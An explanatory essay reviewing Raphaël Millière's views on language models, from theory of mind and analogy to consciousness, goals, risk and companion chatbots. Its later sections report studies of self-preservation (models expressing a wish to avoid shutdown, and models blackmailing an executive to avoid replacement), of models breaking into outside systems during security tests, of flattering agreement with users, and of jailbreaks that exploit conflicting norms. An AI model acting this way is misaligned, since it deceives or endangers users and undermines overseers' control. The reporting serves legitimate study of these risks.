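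The first conclusion was reasonable for GPT-3.5, the model Ullman tested, but Millière applied it to language models in general, and GPT-4 was already out. The final version of Kosinski's paper, published in 2024, used 40 tasks of eight stories each. To solve a task, a model had to get all eight stories right, including some controls in which the character knows the truth. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks, and GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds.

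The same year, James Strachan and colleagues compared models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did at least as well as the people on false beliefs and on indirect requests, which rely on the sort of inference in Millière's party example. It did badly at recognising a faux pas, but when the researchers changed the question, they found that it could work out what the speaker knew and had avoided committing to an answer. Test scores can therefore understate a model's competence as well as overstate it. The results count against the idea that the architecture rules out theory of mind, though they don't settle whether models keep track of people's beliefs in a long conversation as well as they do in short stories.

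### The 83rd Fibonacci number

Millière presented a more favourable example of his own at a New York University conference in March 2023, where he showed that GPT could apparently run a computer program, not just write one. Musser described the demonstration in Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It*.

Millière typed in a program for calculating the 83rd number in the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The model had no tool for running code, but it gave the right answer, 99,194,853,094,755,497. When he asked for the 83rd Fibonacci number directly, the model got it wrong. If it had memorized the number, it would probably have answered both questions correctly, so Millière took the result as evidence that it had worked through the program. He called this "multistep reasoning of a very high degree" and suggested that the model had improvised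 a memory out of attention, the mechanism that relates words to their context.

There is some reason for doubt. Starting from 1 and 1, the program needs 81 additions, each of which depends on the one before. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and signals pass through them once for each token the model writes. To answer without writing out the steps, a model like that would have to fit all 81 additions into those layers before writing the first digit. The program may instead have resembled web pages that print such code beside its output, and so prompted the model to recall a number that it didn't recall when asked the plain question. If the model did write out the steps, its success is easier to believe and less remarkable. Musser reports only that Millière didn't coach it to do so.

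A better test would start the sequence from unusual numbers, such as 5 and 2, because the 83rd term would then be unlikely to appear in the training text. Musser adds that other researchers have confirmed the ability, but that it fails when the calculations are too complex. Millière's later experiment with Wu and Geiger addressed the worry about memorization by using new programs and tracing values through the network, but those programs contained no arithmetic.

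### Horses, ants and asterisks

Millière took more care to rule out memory and shortcuts in a study of analogies. In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (2024), Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues gave people and language models puzzles that were unlikely to be in any training data. In one, "horse" goes with four asterisks, "ant" with six exclamation marks and "chicken" with two exclamation marks, and the solver must say what goes with "human". The answer is two asterisks, because the number of symbols is the number of legs and mammals get asterisks. To find it, the solver has to work out which facts about the animals matter.

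Other puzzles relied on relations between words. If "square" is C C C, "rectangle" is c c c and "circle" is C C, then "oval" should be c c. The researchers varied these puzzles to find out how people and models solved them. They shuffled the rows, added an irrelevant one ("pillow"), replaced the words with unrelated ones, or left only the symbols. In the hardest version, someone who looked only at the symbols would be right 25% of the time.

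The best models matched people in several conditions. On the puzzles about legs and mammals, the best one matched people in every condition and did better than them on the variants that combined several properties, where people did worst. On the puzzles about relations, the order of the rows affected the models more than it affected people, and irrelevant rows led the models to make errors.

Musker and colleagues conclude that language models offer a "how-possibly" explanation of human analogy but probably not a "how-actually" one. That is, a general learning system can solve analogy problems without special machinery for them, but people probably solve them differently. This is a more precise version of what Millière said about exams in 2023. The models have some of the competence that people have, but their unusual errors suggest that it works differently.

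### How tall is tall?

Millière doubted that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, was a useful goal or even a coherent idea. He compared "general" to "tall". A building that is tall for an Italian village would not be tall in New York. Similarly, a rat's intelligence is very general compared with a chess program's but not at all general compared with a person's. He therefore found it hard to see what OpenAI meant by "the first AGI", since generality comes in degrees and has no threshold.

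He mentioned two further objections that other people make. One rests on a theorem that any effective learning system must be somewhat specialised, so there can be no completely general intelligence. The other is that evolution fitted human intelligence to human problems. Millière said that ranking every creature by generality comes close to reviving the medieval scale of nature, which put worms at the bottom and people just below God.

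A vague word can still be useful, though. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports an argument that "we recognize paradigm cases without needing exact boundaries". People have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't, and we can ask which a new system resembles more. We also credit other people with intelligence without looking inside their heads, so on this argument behaviour should be enough for machines too. Millière disagrees that behaviour is enough, because similar behaviour is better evidence of similar abilities in two people than in a person and a network.

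Another response to the comparison with "tall" is to fix a standard. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation behind Chollet's puzzles, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. That definition is clear enough to test, at least in part, but it doesn't show that AGI is a good goal. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that emphasizing AGI makes it harder for researchers to explain why their goals are worthwhile.

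### What was missing in 2023

At the end of the Sentience Institute interview, Millière listed what models still lacked. They needed far more data than a child, learned nothing after training, and forgot a conversation once it was over. They could not yet learn well from video. They took in data passively, whereas babies experiment, for instance by grabbing their feet to find out whether the feet are their own. He thought models probably also needed some metacognition, the ability to reflect on their own thinking.

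Models have improved most at understanding video. By 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 could answer questions about an hour of film. Chatbots can also now recall earlier conversations, but they do it by saving text and rereading it, which is closer to keeping a diary than to human memory.

The best evidence about active learning comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple computer games that appeared in March 2026. The player gets a grid of colours and some permitted actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. A full score means finishing every level in no more moves than people needed on their first attempt. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model scored 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with another, and used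 fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels.

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other setup also preserves its reasoning between moves and condenses it when it gets long. This raised Astra's score from 54.8% to 99.9% on the same effort setting. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the score to the software around the model. OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, and argues in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that agents do best when they remember what they have done. That seems fair, since people don't forget their reasoning between moves either. So Astra can explore and test guesses, which is much of what Millière had asked for. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result impressive but expects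 plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

The evidence on metacognition is mixed. Reasoning models often correct their own mistakes as they write. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested something closer to introspection. He inserted the pattern for a concept into a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

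Models still need far more text than a child hears. Continuous learning has changed the least. Some entries to the ARC competitions adjust their weights while they work on a puzzle, but the setups that helped Astra preserve only text and reasoning, and playing a game does not change its weights.

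## What did he say about conscious chatbots, AI goals and the dangers?

Millière thought it extremely unlikely that the chatbots of 2022 and 2023 were conscious, though he saw no reason why a machine could never be. He also doubted that they had goals of their own, and he was "rather skeptical" that AI threatened human survival. He stressed more everyday dangers, such as impersonation, manipulation and companies selling chatbots as friends or lovers. He expresses more worry about future systems in his papers on AI safety than in his interviews.

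### Interviewing LaMDA

In June 2022 Google engineer Blake Lemoine announced that LaMDA, an unreleased Google chatbot, was sentient. He published a long conversation in which it wrote that it had feelings and a deep fear of being turned off. Google put him on leave and fired him in July.

Millière told Carroll that Lemoine had asked leading questions. For instance, Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, then asked if that was true. Models learn from a lot of science fiction, including stories about sentient machines, so they can easily write as if they were sentient, which fits Millière's image of the stochastic chameleon. The same month, the researcher Janelle Shane asked GPT-3 what it was like to be a squirrel, and it replied that it was exciting to run, jump and play all day.

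Millière also mentioned, on Mindscape and to the Sentience Institute, that Lemoine's belief was religious, as Lemoine had said. That may explain why he believed it, but it doesn't show that it's false, so the objection about leading questions is stronger.

### Speech is not the test

Millière uses "consciousness" to mean subjective experience, such as tasting an apple or watching a sunset, which is absent in dreamless sleep. He told the Sentience Institute that he uses the word interchangeably with "sentience", which some philosophers use for something simpler, the capacity to feel pleasure or pain. A worm would therefore be conscious in his sense if it can feel pain.

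His main argument, in Nautilus' *Does an AI's Ability to Talk Mean It's Conscious?* (July 2022), was that the ability to talk is neither necessary nor sufficient for consciousness. Pets, apes and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses) can't talk, yet they react to harm as if they feel it. To show that talking isn't sufficient, he pointed to LaMDA, which produces talk about feelings without having any.

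That second step comes close to assuming the conclusion, because Lemoine claimed that LaMDA did have feelings. The argument works better if it claims only that a model trained on human writing would talk about feelings whether or not it had any, so such talk isn't evidence either way.

The weaker form also explains why Millière can accept behaviour as evidence about animals. An octopus that tends a wounded arm did not learn to do so from human writing. He added that animals share many brain structures with us, but octopuses share few of them. Their ancestors and ours separated more than 500 million years ago, so the case for octopuses rests mostly on their behaviour.

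Millière explained on Mindscape that consciousness researchers looking for the brain activity behind an experience have to know when the experience occurs, and they ultimately find out by asking. Chatbots can produce reports of any length and detail, but he thought we had very good reasons to believe that they feel nothing. Jack Lindsey's introspection experiment at Anthropic suggests a partial remedy. Lindsey planted a concept in the model, so he could check its report against what he had planted. But a system might be able to detect its internal states without feeling anything.

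### Are there loops in a language model?

Since he couldn't rely on reports, Millière compared the models with what the leading theories of consciousness require. Nobody has a complete theory, he said, but by these standards it was "extremely, extremely unlikely" that current models were conscious. They seemed to lack metacognition, and they had no recurrent processing, in which signals loop back to earlier stages.

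In human vision, signals travel from the eye through a series of brain areas, and later areas send signals back to earlier ones. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme thinks we consciously see something only when these return signals arrive. In a transformer, the signal passes through the layers in one direction.

One reply is that a chatbot's output does loop back, because each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. A long answer therefore takes thousands of passes through the network. Reasoning models, which write out pages of intermediate steps, depend heavily on this loop.

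The loop is very narrow, though. GPT-3's last layer represents each position in the text with 12,288 numbers, but all that returns to the first layer is the token the model picks from a vocabulary of 50,257. A choice among that many options carries at most

log₂ 50,257 ≈ 15.6 bits

Attention gives each layer access to the model's internal states from earlier positions, but only to those produced by the layers below it, so only the output tokens get from the top of the network back to the bottom. Whether this feedback is enough for consciousness depends on the theory. It probably isn't enough for Lamme's, since the brain sends back rich signals while it is still processing a scene. David Chalmers, whose talk on the subject Millière recommended, took the feedback through tokens into account and still put the chance that the models of the time were conscious below 10%.

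Using recurrence as a test has a deeper problem. *The unfolding argument* (2019), by Adrien Doerig and colleagues, points out that engineers can convert a recurrent network that runs for a limited time into a larger one-way network that gives the same output for every input. The two would therefore give identical reports about their experience. Yet scientists came to think recurrence matters partly by studying people's reports, and it is hard to see how identical reports could show that only one of the networks is conscious. Millière's advice to look at structure is still sensible, but theories about which structures matter rest on the kind of evidence he says has failed for machines.

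His argument also applies only to a particular design. Researchers have since built experimental language models that pass internal states back into the network without first turning them into words. Millière allowed for such changes, telling the Sentience Institute that machines could presumably be conscious one day, unless consciousness depends on something specific to carbon-based life.

### Goals of its own

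Carroll asked whether a language model could be an agent with goals. Millière was much more sceptical about this than about semantic competence. He said there seemed to be no evidence that a model had "intrinsic goals or desires", and that it might be a category mistake to look for them. He didn't argue this from the fact that models predict the next word, since he had already rejected that kind of argument. He said a full answer would require defining precisely what an intrinsic goal is and looking for the corresponding computation inside the model.

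He offered two tentative reasons for doubt. The first was that the models learn passively from text they do nothing to shape, whereas having goals may require interaction. He said that training through dialogue would be a little more interactive, "but there is no such thing here". That was true of GPT-3 but less true of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained further on people's rankings of its answers, as he had explained to Carroll earlier in the conversation.

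His other reason was that a model's weights stay fixed once training ends, so the model can't adjust its goals in response to what happens. But Henry Molaison, a patient who lost the ability to form most new memories after brain surgery in 1953, still wanted things and enjoyed crosswords. So lasting learning can't be necessary for having goals, though it may be for acquiring new ones.

Later that year Millière qualified both points. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023) describes how a model can pick up a task from its prompt. If a user supplies several English sentences with their French translations and then a new English sentence, the model translates it. Its weights don't change and the effect disappears with the prompt, but Millière called this a genuine form of learning. He also cited evidence that a model can use examples of experiments in a prompt to work out causal relations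 that weren't in its training. He concluded that passive training doesn't necessarily prevent a model from learning strategies for experiments. He had said in Nautilus the year before that acting on the world was crucial to how children learn about causes.

### The search for power-seeking

As empirical evidence, Millière also told Carroll that Anthropic had sponsored a competition to find out what gets worse as models get larger, and that it had found no "power-seeking". His example of power-seeking was a model that ignores its task and tries to persuade the user to train a bigger version of it. He said this would alarm him and would look very much like an intrinsic goal, but it struck him as far-fetched.

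He was evidently thinking of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest run by researchers from New York University and other institutions. Anyone could enter a task on which larger models did worse. The 11 winning tasks included questions containing the word "not" and instructions to alter a famous quotation. None was about power, but the contest covered only the tasks that entrants chose to submit.

Anthropic had already tested for it more directly. In December 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They used language models to write many test questions, such as whether the model would agree to be shut down. Larger models more often gave answers that expressed a desire to gain resources or preserve their goals. More training with human feedback made models more likely to express a wish to avoid shutdown.

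Millière was right about the contest but left out a more relevant study, published three months before he spoke. He could have answered that study with his point about LaMDA, since asking a model whether it minds being shut down is also a leading question.

That answer is less reassuring about later experiments, in which models took actions. In 2025 Anthropic gave models from several developers control of email accounts at fictional companies. Many of the models, on finding a plan to replace them, tried to blackmail the executive responsible. The researchers had designed the situation to leave few other options, and it may have read like a thriller. But an agent with a real email account can do the same damage whether or not it is playing a part. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described how Claude models broke into real outside systems during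 security tests. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

None of this shows that a model wants power for its own sake. But most people who worry about power-seeking have in mind instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help it achieve something else. More money and computing power would help with almost any task, and a system can't finish its task if someone turns it off. Millière describes the worry this way in his 2023 paper. His doubts about intrinsic goals therefore do little to answer it.

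### "Rather skeptical"

In 2023 Millière told the Sentience Institute that he was "rather skeptical" about whether fears for humanity's existence were justified. Michaël Trazzi, who interviewed him for The Inside View in 2022, described Millière's view more strongly, writing that he "completely disregards" existential risk. Trazzi linked this to Millière's doubts about whether deep learning could generalise well enough.

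Millière is more specific in his papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people want. In *The Alignment Problem in Context*, he wrote that the best language models "do not raise immediate concerns about catastrophic or existential risk". He repeated the sentence in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025). In both papers he was describing the models of the day and left open the question of long-term risk.

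The sentence had become harder to defend by 2025. In May of that year, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. Millière had already written in both papers that future systems might plausibly help malicious users design weapons that would otherwise require considerable expertise. He expected dangerous knowledge to become more of a problem as models grew, whether or not they ever reached human-like intelligence.

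Millière was pessimistic about preventing misuse. Developers fine-tune models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but these norms can conflict, and malicious users exploit this by making a dangerous request look like one that deserves help. In 2023 he traced the weakness to models' ability to learn from a prompt. That ability makes models useful, so he thought developers could not remove the weakness without severely damaging the models. By 2025 he put more emphasis on what models lack. He argued that fine-tuning gives them "shallow behavioral dispositions", whereas people can stop and consider which norm matters more. Training models to reason step by step had not solved the problem and had introduced new weaknesses.

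Millière concluded that if developers can't block known attacks on current models, we should be concerned about more capable ones built in the same way. He also thought that restricting the release of model weights, as some regulators want to do, was unlikely to prevent misuse, because a malicious user can attack a model through an ordinary online service.

### Companions for sale

The danger Millière spoke about most forcefully in 2023 was that some companies make money from people's readiness to treat even a simple chatbot as a person, which can do harm even when no user is malicious. Researchers call this readiness the ELIZA effect, after a 1960s program. In an interview with the Sentience Institute, he named Replika, whose "virtual companions" the company marketed as friends, mentors and romantic or sexual partners. He called the business model "really unethical" and said that people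 falling in love with these products was "a disaster waiting to happen".

According to the summary on his website, Millière used his Congreso Futuro talk to call for clear public explanations of how chatbots work and for responsible marketing. The summary includes no proposal for a ban.

Companion chatbots have since become popular. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) reports that Replika, Character.AI and XiaoIce each have millions of active users, and cites a Common Sense Media estimate that 52% of American teenagers interact with AI companions. In 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. But Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% said it had stopped them thinking about suicide. The lawsuit concerns one case and the survey relies on users' own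 accounts, so neither can show how companions affect people on average.

In a controlled trial, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found that using AI for a month had no discernible benefit for people's psychological or social health, although participants showed signs of continuing to want it. Those who used relationship-seeking AI came to see it as relatively more like a friend than a tool. A month of use also shifted people's beliefs about whether AI is conscious. The lack of benefit doesn't amount to a disaster, but the results support Millière's concern that these products change what people believe about machines.

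By August 2025, when he spoke to The Guardian about people using chatbots in place of therapists, he also saw a use for them. Human therapists are expensive, and he thought a chatbot coach available at any hour to guide someone through an exercise could help. But he worried about chatbots' constant praise, which he said people aren't used to unless they are billionaires or politicians surrounded by flatterers. He also wondered how a generation that grows up with chatbot companions that never disagree or get bored will treat other people.

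The fine-tuning step he had described to Carroll is part of the cause. Raters tend to like answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their preferences learns to agree. Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people too much. Millière's 2025 paper lists this uncritical agreement among the risks to ordinary users, and adds that companion apps make such risks worse because they encourage people to treat the software as human.

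### Two mistakes with one source

Millière saw companion apps as an extreme case of overclaiming, or crediting models with more than they can do. He thought much overclaiming was financially motivated, since companies and their investors gain from promising human-level AI. He said underclaiming often comes from a good motive, because people who worry about ethics want to resist the hype. But he thought they overcorrected and left the public unprepared for misuse.

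Samuel Bowman of New York University had warned about this in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022). One of his complaints was that researchers cite the failures of old or weak models as if they applied to the latest ones. The same complaint could be made about Millière's own conclusion about theory of mind, which he based on tests of GPT-3.5.

In a November 2023 Vox essay, *Why it's important to remember that AI isn't human*, he and the philosopher Charles Rathkopf argued that people both overrate and underrate chatbots because they treat the human mind as the only possible kind. Until recently, anything that could hold a conversation had a human mind, so people tend to assume that a fluent chatbot has the rest of one too. When it makes an error that no person would make, they may swing to the opposite view and decide that it has no real abilities.

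### Rights and the off switch

Carroll's last question was whether we might soon want to give AI systems rights. Millière didn't think we should in the near future. He said protecting a system's rights might mean harming people, and asked whether someone who turned the system off would be guilty of something like murder and have to go to prison.

Refusing rights could also be a serious mistake if a system turned out to be conscious, because it might then be wrong to hurt it or shut it down. Millière mentioned that some philosophers think being an agent or a person is enough to make such treatment wrong, even without consciousness. He called the choice a "damned if you, damned if you don't scenario", in the transcript's wording. He thought it best to avoid the choice by not building systems that give us serious reason to think they might be sentient, an idea he credited to a recent newspaper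 article by Henry Shevlin and Eric Schwitzgebel.

The advice is harder to follow than it sounds, because developers who want more capable systems may unintentionally build ones whose consciousness is in doubt. Millière listed metacognition among the things models still needed, and its absence was one of his reasons for thinking that they weren't conscious.

Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, are each guarding against one of the two errors in Millière's dilemma. Anthropic describes itself as highly uncertain about whether its models have moral status, and in October 2026 it announced a ban on "sustained and needless" cruelty towards them, as Business Standard reported. Suleyman says AI systems are not conscious. According to TechSpot, he has called efforts to protect their welfare "very dangerous" because he thinks models trained to believe their welfare matters will be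 very hard to control.
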